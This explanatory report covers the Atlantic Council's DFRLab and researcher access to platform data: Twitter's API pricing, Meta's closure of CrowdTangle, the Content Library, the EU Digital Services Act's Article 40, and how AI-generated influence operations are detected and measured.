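# The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab on researcher access to platform data

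## DFRLab and the closing of Twitter's and Meta's research tools

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) investigates disinformation and foreign interference using public online evidence, such as social media posts and website records. It is part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that works on international affairs. Much of the lab's work concerns influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to sway public opinion or behaviour. To expose one, researchers need to see what many accounts posted and when, but social media companies decide how much of this outsiders can see. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shut down a tool that researchers and journalists had used for years to monitor both platforms. DFRLab joined the protest against Meta's decision, and its fellows, outside experts attached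 to the lab, argue that platforms should give independent researchers access to their data.

The Atlantic Council started DFRLab in 2016. The lab says it has more than 30 experts and staff on five continents, who also train researchers elsewhere and write policy recommendations. According to the Atlantic Council's page *Digital Forensic Research Lab*, it has carried out over 1,000 investigations. Its policy work has been called the Democracy + Tech Initiative since 2019. DFRLab's *Graham Brookie*, a profile of the lab's senior director, describes the initiative both as the lab's policy practice and as one of five technology programmes he oversees, so the lab and the initiative are not clearly separate. The lab remains active, and the newest entry in its *Latest Research* is a November 2026 study of political messages in Facebook groups of the Armenian diaspora.

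For an earlier investigation of the same Armenian election, *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), DFRLab collected over 1,650 original posts from forty-five campaigns on X, formerly Twitter, and mapped the connections among more than 450 accounts that appeared across most of the campaigns. The map showed a tight cluster, and many of the accounts had already turned up around elections in other countries, a pattern that no single post would have revealed.

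Work of this kind goes much faster with an API (application programming interface), which lets software request a platform's data in bulk. Suppose investigators suspect that a group of accounts is pushing a forged news story. They can write a short program that uses the API to collect every public post containing the story's link, instead of opening the accounts one by one and taking notes. The program returns a table with the author, time and text of each post. Sorting it by time shows who posted first, and comparing accounts shows which ones keep posting the same links within minutes of each other, a common sign of coordination.

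CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for searching and tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, included a web dashboard where users could keep lists of accounts, follow their new posts and see which ones drew the most reactions. The dashboard required no programming, and CrowdTangle could also feed data to other software. *Research Tools*, DFRLab's index of its studies, lists two from 2024 under the CrowdTangle label. One followed the spread of Kenya's tax protests online and found that people kept calling for President Ruto's resignation after the tax bill was withdrawn. The other examined Georgian media during protests against a "foreign agent" law and found that television channels critical of the law outperformed pro-government ones. Judged by these headline findings, both studies measured open debate more than they exposed hidden actors. The Georgian study appeared in November 2024, so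 any CrowdTangle data in it must predate the tool's closure that August.

Documents published under DFRLab's name differ in how closely they represent the lab's own position. The Atlantic Council's reports, including *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), carry a notice that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that neither the Council nor its donors determine or necessarily endorse the conclusions. A DFRLab report is therefore evidence of what its authors think, and an article by a fellow likewise represents the fellow's views. An open letter that the lab signs as an organisation comes closer to a position of the lab, even if dozens of others sign the same text.

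### Twitter ends free access

Twitter opened its first API in September 2006, and access stayed free for most purposes for the next sixteen years. Facebook was larger but shared far less data with outsiders, so academics studying social media tended to focus on Twitter. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) puts the free academic plan's limit at 100 million tweets a month.

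On 2 February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter's developer team announced that free access to its API would end in a week. Hendrix (2023) reported in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* that Musk said the change was meant to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators" and that the company might charge $100 a month.

Kaicheng Yang, who led the development of Botometer, a tool for detecting automated Twitter accounts, told Hendrix that the fee would miss many of the bot sellers it targeted, because they run their accounts through simulated Android phones and don't need the API. The fee threatened Yang's own tool, but Twitter's next step supports his objection. After criticism, the company promised a free tier that could post tweets but not read them. A measure against manipulators would more naturally have restricted posting, which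 bots need, and allowed reading, which researchers need. Nieman Lab's Joshua Benton thought the real motive was revenue, which fits the evidence better.

After several postponements, Twitter published its prices on 29 March. The $100 tier allowed 10,000 tweets a month, which was one ten-thousandth of the old academic allowance and fewer than nineteen tweets for each of the 535 members of the US Congress. Anyone who needed more had to buy an enterprise contract at $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Twitter had previously offered researchers the Decahose, a live sample of 10% of all tweets, at low cost. In an open letter of 3 April, which Nieman Lab reprinted, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and civil-society researchers, calculated that even the top enterprise contract delivered 80% fewer tweets than the Decahose at about 400 times the price.

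The coalition had also asked researchers what they stood to lose. They named over 250 projects, on subjects from elections to public health, and the coalition counted at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and shared code, that the new prices would end. These figures come from a voluntary questionnaire and cover projects at risk before the new terms took effect, so they are better evidence of how much work depended on the API than of how much stopped. The high prices were still in place in late 2024, when Nina Jankowicz, who runs a non-profit that exposes disinformation campaigns, told NOTUS for *Political Disinformation Is Getting Harder to Track on Social Media* (2024) that X's $42,000 a month was beyond her organization's budget.

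DFRLab's Armenian investigation suggests that outside teams can still do case studies of campaigns that somebody has already noticed. Its 1,650 posts are about a sixth of one month's allowance on the $100 tier of 2023, and a patient team could gather that many by hand. Estimating what share of a whole conversation such campaigns make up, or finding a campaign that nobody yet suspects, takes far larger samples.

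In June 2023, two months after the coalition's letter, the task force that DFRLab had convened on the future of the web published *Scaling Trust on the Web*. More than forty experts from industry, academia, civil society and philanthropy took part, so the findings are more theirs than the lab's. The second key finding, on what academics, journalists and civil society contribute to safer online spaces, begins with researchers' access. The members wrote that earlier efforts had concentrated on getting data to researchers, which they thought useful but insufficient. Outsiders also lacked knowledge of how companies moderate, including the practices, tools and policies of "trust and safety" teams, the staff who handle abuse on a platform. Company transparency reports did not capture these, and the task force called for new systems that would give researchers this broader information, "not just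 outcomes data".

The finding concerns a different gap in access and does not mention Twitter's API, which had shown researchers what people posted but never how Twitter decided which posts to remove or promote. The finding is at best an indirect response to the API's closure, but it shows that a DFRLab project was asking for wider access a year before the dispute with Meta.

### Meta closes CrowdTangle

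CrowdTangle began as an independent company in 2011. Meta bought it in 2016, made it free and opened it to more news organisations, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024). Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino built a system that searched CrowdTangle data for accounts that were coordinating to share links, and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. Kevin Roose of the New York Times used CrowdTangle to set up an automated Twitter account that listed the US pages whose link posts drew the most engagement. Right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives. Meta offered the tool to election officials in every US state in 2020, and credited it with helping officials in Louisiana to spot false polling hours the year before, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times.

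On 14 March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta would replace it with the Meta Content Library, a tool open to approved researchers in a controlled environment. The Mozilla Foundation organised a first protest letter in March, and DFRLab joined a second one, which was sent to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 May. DFRLab is listed as an organisational signatory in both published copies of the second letter. The copy published by Human Rights Watch (2024) also lists Emerson Brooking of the lab and Rose Jackson of the Democracy + Tech Initiative as individual signatories. The copy from the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) omits their names and lists the initiative as an organisation.

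The signatories asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle fully working and open to new users until at least 31 January 2025, after the next president's inauguration. They also asked Meta to give organisations already on CrowdTangle access to the Content Library as organisations, or through a simpler application, and to answer each complaint within 21 days. Meta closed CrowdTangle on the planned date, although the European Commission had by then opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, partly over the closure. Ortutay (2024), in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*, reported the shutdown on 14 August.

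Defending the decision, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" that could not measure how many people saw a post, and so captured only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice". Other spokespeople said the Content Library held data on a wider range of accounts. In a 2024 letter to congressional offices, Meta's vice-president Kevin Martin wrote that the company had been developing the new tools since 2020, with researchers' feedback, and would keep improving them. Meta also presented the change as a step towards meeting the DSA's rules on data access.

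The point about reach is a good one. CrowdTangle counted reactions, and a post can collect many from a small, excitable audience while far more people see a duller post. Roose's list ranked what provoked people, which may differ from what most people saw. The Content Library does supply view counts. That is a reason to build the new tool, but it doesn't explain why Meta had to close the old one before an election, four years after urging election officials to use it. The cost of maintaining an ageing product might explain it, though the signatories were asking for less than six more months.

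### Which complaints still hold

The May letter listed many faults in the Content Library, and Meta has since rebuilt much of the library. The table compares CrowdTangle with the library as it was around the time of the letter and as it is in 2026. In the row on export, a clean room is a secured remote computer on which researchers can analyse data but not take it away.

| | CrowdTangle | Content Library, spring 2024 | Content Library, 2026 |
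|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Organisations, including newsrooms | Academic and non-profit researchers; Meta's fact-checking partners | Academic and non-profit researchers, after outside review |
| Accounts covered | Fewer accounts overall; no view counts or comments | Pages, groups and events; personal profiles if verified or with 25,000 followers | The same, with the follower threshold at 100; also Threads and WhatsApp channels |
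| Export | Any public data in the system | Spreadsheets for large or verified accounts; API data stays in a clean room | Spreadsheets under disputed thresholds; API data stays in a clean room |
| Search | All matches, plus the growth of accounts over time | Top 1,000 matches on screen; no exact phrases | Top 1,000 on screen; phrases of up to five words; text inside images |

Coverage has improved most. According to its changelog, Meta lowered the follower threshold for viewing personal profiles from 25,000 to 1,000 in November 2024, and to 100 in November 2025. This is a large gain for anyone looking for influence operations, since fake profiles seldom have 25,000 followers. Meta has also fixed a gap that the May letter did not raise. The version current that spring excluded public content from Russia, Belarus, Iran and Venezuela, among other places, according to Meta's guide. That was a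 serious gap in an election year for a lab that spends so much of its time on Russia. Since November 2024, the excluded countries have been China, North Korea, South Korea and Togo.

The complaint about teamwork mostly no longer applies. Researchers can now share searches, dashboards and lists of accounts, and Meta's *Making Research Easier* (2025) introduced ways for colleagues to organise a project together and reproduce one another's analysis. The signatories also claimed that the library showed no overall trend for a keyword. That was out of date either when they wrote it or within three months, because Meta's guide to the spring 2024 version describes a graph of this trend. The new dashboards show feeds of posts and trends in posting, but nothing quite replaces the CrowdTangle screen that charted an account's growth.

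Meta's documents give different follower thresholds for exporting data from personal profiles. An overview page updated in April 2026 allows spreadsheet downloads for profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers, while Meta's *Data dictionary* puts the figure at 100. Both give 15,000 for Pages, the public profiles of businesses and organisations. If the dictionary is right, the complaint about export has lost much of its force for personal profiles, but it still applies to the API. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Meta forbids any download of API data from its clean room and says it erases researchers' output there on the first of every month, so that posts their authors have since deleted or hidden also disappear from the research copy. This protects ordinary users who change their minds, but it also helps operators who delete evidence that investigators may need. NetLab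 UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, judged in its *Threads* that the API falls below a minimal standard of transparency unless researchers can extract data to their own computers.

Search has improved but is still awkward. Meta warns users of the web tool that the 1,000 results on screen are not necessarily representative and can change slightly from day to day, which is close to what the signatories had complained about. The API returns up to 100,000 results per query, and each researcher can retrieve up to 500,000 records a week. Moving between the library and the live platform is hard because researchers cannot search the library by a post's web address or use the library's identifier for a post to find it on Facebook.

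For-profit newsrooms still cannot get access. A think tank can plausibly qualify, because Meta admits non-profit institutes that have public-interest research as a core activity. The signatories had wanted access for whole organisations, but a lead researcher still applies for a particular research programme and invites collaborators, who submit their own applications. A substantially different programme needs a new application. Requests have gone through Meta's own portal since December 2025, and CASD, a French centre for secure data access, now reviews them. Meta's clean room is free, but the alternative at the University of Michigan began charging in 2026. ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026) announced a monthly fee of $371, plus $1,000 for new users to get started.

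On 24 October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was giving researchers too little access to its data, according to Bellissens of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Seventeen days later, Meta lowered the follower threshold to 100. It is unclear whether the Commission's finding prompted the change.

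## Why outside access matters for detecting AI-driven influence operations

Fake accounts used to be easier to detect because the people running them pasted the same message under dozens of names and used real people's photographs, which investigators could trace. Generative AI removes much of that evidence by rewording the message for each account and creating pictures of people who don't exist. Investigators then have to rely more on how accounts behave: when they joined, when they post, which links they share and whose posts they engage with. Finding these patterns requires comparing many accounts, and the platforms control the data needed to do that.

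DFRLab has stated parts of this argument, and its practice implies the rest. *Scaling Trust on the Web*, the 2023 report of the Atlantic Council lab's task force, says that generative AI reduces the money, time and skill needed to mass-produce realistic fakes. The report also favours laws requiring platforms to give researchers access, but it makes that point when discussing regulation and does not base it on its point about AI. In 2025 two DFRLab researchers added that newer image generators had defeated many of the older ways of spotting a fake face.

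Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, written early in 2024, makes the point about text more clearly than the lab does. It describes older operations as "somewhat discoverable" because of their recycled photos and repetitive or ungrammatical messages. It adds that researchers without platform data could not tell whether operations were reaching their audiences or what AI was adding to them. One can infer from how DFRLab works that it needs behavioural data more than before, and needs it in bulk.

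Even before generative AI, Facebook wrote that its investigators "focus on behavior rather than content" (Facebook, 2020). It was announcing the removal of one network from China and another from the Philippines under its ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. AI therefore strengthens an existing reason for wanting account data.

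### Two hundred accounts that never repeat themselves

In a hypothetical case, a city plans a toll on its main bridge, and 200 fake accounts oppose it in posts written by a language model. The platform shows when each account joined. An analyst who opens the posts one at a time finds a nurse who would pay the toll twice a day, a van driver worried about his margins, and so on. The wording differs, the profile pictures look ordinary, and real people do object to tolls, so she has no reason to suspect any of the accounts.

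Suppose she now has a month of public posts about the toll from 4,000 accounts. She runs a program that looks for accounts repeatedly sharing the same links within ten minutes of one another, and it finds a cluster of 200. She then tests the cluster by checking when the accounts joined, which the program did not use. Of the 200 accounts, 170 (85%) joined during the same nine days in March, compared with 76 (2%) of the other 3,800. The accounts almost certainly have something in common, but it need not be deception. A genuine campaign group might have asked its members to sign up then and share its articles as soon as they came out.

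The platform can settle this with its internal data. If 185 of the accounts log in from the same three phones, they probably don't belong to volunteers. If the accounts log in from 200 phones in 200 homes, the analyst has found a protest movement, and a platform that removed it on her evidence would be silencing real people. Even in the first case, the login data would not identify who paid for the work.

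### Two DFRLab investigations

In 2024, the operators of a French-language site published their instructions to the AI, a cruder mistake than any in the example. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) started from a website that impersonated President Emmanuel Macron's party and promised €100 to people who voted for the party's candidates. A supposed news outlet called France en colère ("France in anger") promoted the offer. The outlet ran on WordPress, a common publishing platform, and DFRLab used the WordPress API to copy the entire archive of 5,486 articles.

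Most of the articles were reposts from a defunct site that Russia had sponsored. At least 237 still contained prompts, the instructions given to a language model. More than 200 of these included a request in French to rewrite the article with "a conservative stance against the Macron administration's liberal policies". DFRLab then searched the archive for the names of France's ten leading newspapers and found 52 articles that cited one of them. Fourteen seemed to contain the prompt. The model had apparently rewritten the other 38 without leaving the prompt in the text, so 237 is a minimum for the number of articles it rewrote.

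DFRLab thought the site could belong to CopyCop, a Russian operation that the security company Recorded Future had described that May. The links to the defunct Russian site support this, as does the promotion on pro-Russian Telegram channels. The time zone recorded in an image file, two hours ahead of Greenwich, is much weaker evidence. DFRLab speculatively matched it to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, but France is also two hours ahead in June. The dates also complicate the link to the snap election, since most of the articles with prompts appeared in February and March, months before Macron called it. Only the €100 hoax was plainly about that vote.

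DFRLab's study documents what the operators produced but gives no figures for how many people read the articles or came across the hoax on a large platform, so their influence is unknown. Platform data could have helped measure it. The evidence of AI use, however, came from the operators' own website, where no social media company could have withheld it.

DFRLab's May 2025 study of fake faces, *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, makes a better case for bulk data. It compares two generations of image software. In the older kind, one neural network produced faces and another compared them with real photographs until a fake passed. These programs garbled glasses, earrings, collars and backgrounds, so investigators learned to check those details. Newer tools such as Midjourney start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description,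 and they handle most of those details well. The researchers made their own test images, varying only the nationality in a request for a woman in front of a monument, and reviewed pictures from networks the lab had already examined.

Investigators could now find some useful clues by comparing pictures across accounts. A campaign aimed at American and Canadian politicians and users still relied on the older kind of generated face. In another operation, probably by the same group, more than 100 accounts on X used lifelike portraits from newer tools, and some of the same invented men appeared on several accounts with slight differences. Because Midjourney produces four versions of an image at a time, DFRLab reasoned that a set of two or three lookalikes might point to other undiscovered accounts. A network that promoted the president of the 2023 climate summit in Dubai also repeated itself,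 using similarly composed pictures of women in front of local landmarks.

The researchers could not tell from the pictures who ran the accounts. Meta and OpenAI attributed the North American campaign to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and journalists and an Israeli watchdog group reported that a government ministry had paid for it. DFRLab could only surmise that Midjourney had made the lifelike portraits, and the missing lookalikes remained hypothetical. Because the researchers worked from accounts already under suspicion, they could not estimate how often a real studio portrait would strike them as "too perfect". That would require a large sample of ordinary profiles of known origin. They also wrote that it was not yet clear how users respond to AI images. Several flaws they still found useful for spotting such images, such as misshapen hands and misspelled words, were already becoming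 rarer.

### Following behaviour in 2026

Comments under left-wing Filipino activists' Facebook posts led DFRLab to a network that accused the activists of supporting communist insurgents, partly through AI-generated images. *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) reports that many of the commenting profiles were locked or nearly empty. The investigators checked which pages the more open profiles had liked and found six obscure ones with similar names, all created between 26 February and 24 April 2026. They wrote that shared likes alone would have been a weak signal, but largely the same profiles also commented on and shared the six pages' posts.

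The lab mapped likes, follows and reposts and concluded with moderate confidence that an army battalion, or people connected to it, might be involved. It could not exclude unpaid supporters or a private contractor, and it wrote that a definitive attribution would require more than open sources provide. Facebook's login records would be the obvious place to look for further evidence. The investigation also weakens part of the argument about AI. Many profiles in the domestic network posted identical comments, so these operators did not vary their wording even though AI had made it easy to do so.

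DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels that mixed real news with invented events, including the destruction of the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. Some had AI-generated presenters, and at least one had left a chatbot's suggestions in its video descriptions. The report also relies on how the channels behaved. Different channels posted near-identical videos, and eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

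The channels' lifetime views exceeded 1.8 billion, a total that doesn't measure the audience for the AI videos because it may include years of unrelated videos. One channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that the operators converted older channels into AI content farms in 2025. A history of views by date would separate views of the AI videos from earlier views. The lab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the channels received any of the revenue. Knowing this would help determine whether this was an influence operation or a business that made money from war news.

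### When outside research changes what platforms do

Access is of more use if platforms act on what outsiders find. Shiffman and Silverman (2025), in *The Case for Transparency*, collected cases in which they did:

- In 2022 the researcher Marc Owen Jones used Twitter's API to identify fake accounts promoting the hashtag #IStandWithPutin. Twitter removed the network, and its then head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, credited independent research with helping the company find accounts that broke its rules.
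- In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory used CrowdTangle to study 18 Facebook pages that backed Saif Gaddafi, a son of Libya's former ruler. The pages often posted identical messages at the same moment, and Facebook took them down.
- In 2024 Australia's ABC News used CrowdTangle and Facebook's library of advertisements to expose five pages, run from Nigeria, that spread Russian talking points before the British election. Meta shut them down within days.

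In 2022, DFRLab used CrowdTangle to expose a set of fake pages, groups and profiles aimed at undermining Western confidence in Ukraine. Meta examined these together with others that German media had found, and uncovered a network of 1,633 accounts and 703 pages. DFRLab and the German media supplied the leads, and Meta could follow them using data that only it had. Outsiders and the company divided the work in the same way in the example of the 200 accounts.

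Silverman co-founded CrowdTangle. The collection consists of successes, so it cannot show how often platforms ignore such research. Shiffman and Silverman concede that it is hard to tie one project to one decision, because companies respond to pressure from many sides. The removals are still fairly convincing evidence that the research had an effect, since the platforms took down the same accounts the researchers had named. However, most of the removals involved operations that predate the spread of generative AI, and the researchers relied on tools that have since closed or become very expensive.

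### What the companies find by themselves

Platforms also catch operations without outside help. Facebook's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From the Philippines* (2019) credits an internal investigation with finding a network whose pages were followed by about 3.6 million accounts. AI companies can also see operators at work before anything reaches a platform. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for posts in the voices of Americans and hid their location. Some of the resulting comments blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices, according to OpenAI, but public posts would not have revealed the prompts.

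OpenAI has an interest in that subject because it needs data centres, as the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop pointed out. Outsiders cannot check the prompts, and they learn only of the cases that a company decides to publish. An operator who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer leaves no prompts with OpenAI. Still, posts and prompts can complement each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes how the company's investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and found a website full of copied and misattributed academic work.

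Operators can disguise behaviour too, which is a harder problem for the argument. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, a 2026 blog post, reports that covert Russian and Chinese accounts on X increasingly behave like human users. The firm is a contractor that sells this kind of analysis, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but DFRLab came across a related trick in the Philippines. Two profiles from Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network, had posted the logo of a vendor that sells Facebook accounts on Telegram. Someone who buys 200 old accounts avoids the cluster of joining dates that exposed the invented campaign against the toll. If such methods spread, bulk public data will also lose some of its value, and investigators will depend more on internal records. EU law treats access to those records separately.

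### How much of the problem is AI

Early figures suggested that AI played a modest part in misleading content. Brookings calculated that in the year after ChatGPT's release, only a little over 1% of the notes X users wrote to correct misleading posts mentioned AI. Among about 1,300 claims that the US fact-checkers PolitiFact had rated false, the share was 6%. Both counts predate most of the 2024 elections, but the EU's figures for that year also point to a limited role. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, found 41 cases of AI use in 2024, about 8% of that year's sample, which EUvsDisinfo, the service's project on Russian disinformation, puts at 505 incidents.

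The share has since risen steeply. EEAS (2026) found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it detected in 2025, or 27%. The service warns that its samples are selective, so the increase may partly reflect what its analysts looked for. It also judged that much of the AI material was poor, with operators preferring "quantity over quality", and that few real users engaged with it. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) also found that the campaign had hardly any audience among Tibetans, although its AI imagery had become more sophisticated. OpenAI's Russian case did slightly better. CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* places it at the low end of level three on a six-level scale of reach, with some signs that it had reached real audiences.

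Investigators can count only the operations that someone has detected, and clumsy ones are easier to detect. The count also depends on access to data. X accounted for 88% of the content that the EEAS recorded in 2025, partly because its data is easier to obtain than that of most other large platforms, although many researchers cannot afford it. The sample therefore cannot show whether X hosts most of the manipulation.

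Better measurement may therefore be a stronger reason for access than better detection. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on the harms of generative AI to public information and found that only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off surveys or experiments. To know whether AI has made influence operations bigger or more effective, researchers would need a record of what such operations produced before. Most existing work, including DFRLab's investigations, consists of separate case studies, which cannot supply that record. Researchers would need to collect data regularly across whole platforms to build it.

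Mark Scott, a senior resident fellow at the lab's Democracy + Tech Initiative, argued in *The Case for Supporting Social Media Data Access* (2025) that policymakers' "fixation on AI is a mistake" because it makes the unsolved problems of social media a lower priority. Part of his complaint was about funding. The US government had cut funding for digital policy work, and many philanthropies were moving from social media to AI, while a shared replacement for tools like CrowdTangle would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

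The lab's research has a different emphasis. Six of the twelve studies in DFRLab's *Social Media* listing from December 2025 to November 2026 are labeled "Artificial Intelligence". Studying AI-made propaganda is consistent with objecting to how governments and donors set their priorities, and such studies require the same access that Scott wants. But he argues for access because outsiders know little about how the platforms influence what people see, which would be a reason for it even if AI propaganda continued to find few readers.

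## What DFRLab's fellows ask of the EU's Digital Services Act

EU law already gives researchers a right to much of the access that Scott, DFRLab's main writer on the subject, argues for. Article 40 of the DSA obliges the largest platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study systemic risks. These are broad harms listed in the law, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and fundamental rights. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Scott's proposals are about who can use this law, with what tools and at whose expense, and he has not asked for a different one.

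### Two routes to the data

Public-data access under Article 40(12) covers what anyone can already see on a platform, such as posts and their like counts. Researchers apply to the platform, which decides whether to grant access. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a Commission guide, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep personal data secure and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. The platform must then supply the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. If the city with the bridge toll were in the EU, the analyst could use this route to collect posts from her 4,000 accounts.

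Vetted access, under Article 40(4), covers data that the public cannot see, including a company's internal documents and records of how people use its platform. It would cover the login records that could settle the toll case. Applicants must meet the conditions for public data, be affiliated with a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the DSA. Researchers may apply in their own country, but the regulator where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* asks researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

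DFRLab could plausibly apply for public data. Vetted access would be harder, because EU law defines a research organisation as one that exists mainly for scientific research or teaching. A think tank may not qualify, so the lab might need a university partner.

Vetted access became usable only after the Commission adopted detailed supplementary rules, called a delegated act, in July 2025. The rules took effect that October. They created an online portal for applications and gave regulators 80 working days to respond, though a regulator can extend the deadline. Platforms should also publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. When a regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies how the researchers will get the data, for example as files or inside a secure computing environment.

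Platforms can suggest conditions for access, but the regulator does not have to accept them, according to the act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A platform also may not make vetted researchers delete data on its own schedule, as Meta does in its clean room, unless the regulator's request includes that condition. The delegated act did not change access to public data, for which platforms still write the application forms and judge the applicants.

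### An application by each route

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes a hypothetical applicant whose project could easily be one of DFRLab's. She works in the United States and wants public posts from X to study influence operations against elections in several countries, some in the EU. Marsh and Seiling based the example on the Commission's December 2025 decision against X, which Republicans on a US congressional committee published in January 2026.

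X would have rejected her because she was outside the EU. It would also have objected that she was studying what bad actors did on X instead of how X worked, and that some of her data concerned elections outside the EU. She might have waited more than a month for a reply, although X required applicants to answer its questions within two weeks. X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications.

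The Commission rejected all of these objections. Researchers may work from anywhere and do not need the backing of an institution. They may study how people use a platform and collect posts about elections worldwide if this helps them understand threats to European elections. The Commission also ruled that access must be free.

A real application for vetted access went badly for different reasons. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, sought TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted to know whether hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams had given some candidates an unfair advantage. Some of the data was public but hard to get through TikTok's API. The rest was internal, such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's enforcement guidelines.

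The team applied to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. That regulator could give only a non-binding opinion, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven points. The researchers had not sufficiently justified the data and the period they asked for, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They also did not prove they were eligible, despite working full-time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.

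Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a request for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security officers. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. Their case doesn't prove that the requirements are too strict, but two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, and a small organisation without lawyers would probably have done worse.

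Even after approval, TikTok could have asked for changes to the request or for mediation. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may also have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law.

### What Scott proposes

In *How to Ensure Broad Access to Social Media Data*, Scott (2024) set out his plans as he started at DFRLab, two months after the Commission first accused X of withholding public data. He wrote that bringing charges against platforms was "only half of the solution". He said most research depended on long-standing relationships with the companies and was largely confined to elite American universities. He wanted access for as many non-commercial researchers as possible, including people outside the EU and experts on subjects such as immigration or climate change who cannot program. They would need tools that require no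 code, allow comparisons between platforms and work quickly enough to catch harm as it happens. He thought governments should pay for much of this without getting direct access to people's posts.

The Commission's decision on X has since given Scott much of what he wanted on eligibility, at least for public data. He also regretted that the rules left out almost all journalists. The ruling that applicants need no affiliation may help freelancers, but a profit-making newspaper must still show that it is independent of commercial interests. Scott expected an independent body to vet researchers. Instead, platforms vet applicants for public data, and regulators vet the rest and can consult outside experts.

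By March 2025, Scott had turned to funding and training. In *The Next Step in Social Media Data Access*, Scott (2025) reported on workshops that Columbia University and the Hertie School in Berlin were holding with researchers and regulators. He called for shared infrastructure, training in data protection, and paid placements for researchers inside regulators. The placements create a difficulty because researchers must also be free to criticise the agencies that approve their requests. Scott called this a "tricky balance" and proposed combining hands-off public support with non-government funding.

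The workshops involved more than 120 experts and led to a report for funders that October, *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025). The report makes thirteen recommendations and puts each into a cost band.

| Estimated cost | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Over $500,000 | Shared data infrastructure; public grants for independent research |
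| $200,000–$500,000 | Legal clarity on scraping and data donation |
| $75,000–$200,000 | Legal protection and a defence fund for researchers; international ethics standards; security training; coordination among researchers; information sharing with regulators |
| $25,000–$75,000 | Template documents; training for newcomers; placements at regulators; talks with data-protection authorities; a collection of model studies |

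The top cost band has no upper limit, and the infrastructure would need tens of millions of dollars a year for three to five years. The eleven recommendations in the lower bands would cost between $700,000 and about $1.9 million in total. A single foundation could pay for all of them, including templates that might have helped the Dutch team avoid some of its mistakes. The report does not rank its recommendations, but workshop participants thought the others would build on the infrastructure, which is by far the hardest to fund.

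Scott was also one of twenty contributors to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), which proposes a common minimum standard for access to public data. The standard covers posts that reach exceptionally large audiences, the accounts of governments and politicians, other prominent public accounts, and businesses and advertising. It counts influence within a country or language as well as worldwide, because a very large audience in Albania would be small by American standards. Platforms would provide a regularly updated source of data, answer requests for custom datasets and allow researchers to collect data independently.

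A standard based on influence is better suited to studying what people see than to finding hidden operations. None of the 200 accounts opposing the toll would have to be prominent, and each post might reach only a small audience. Meta's Content Library already covers far smaller accounts than the standard would. The contributors call their standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and DFRLab's investigators would need considerably more access than it provides.

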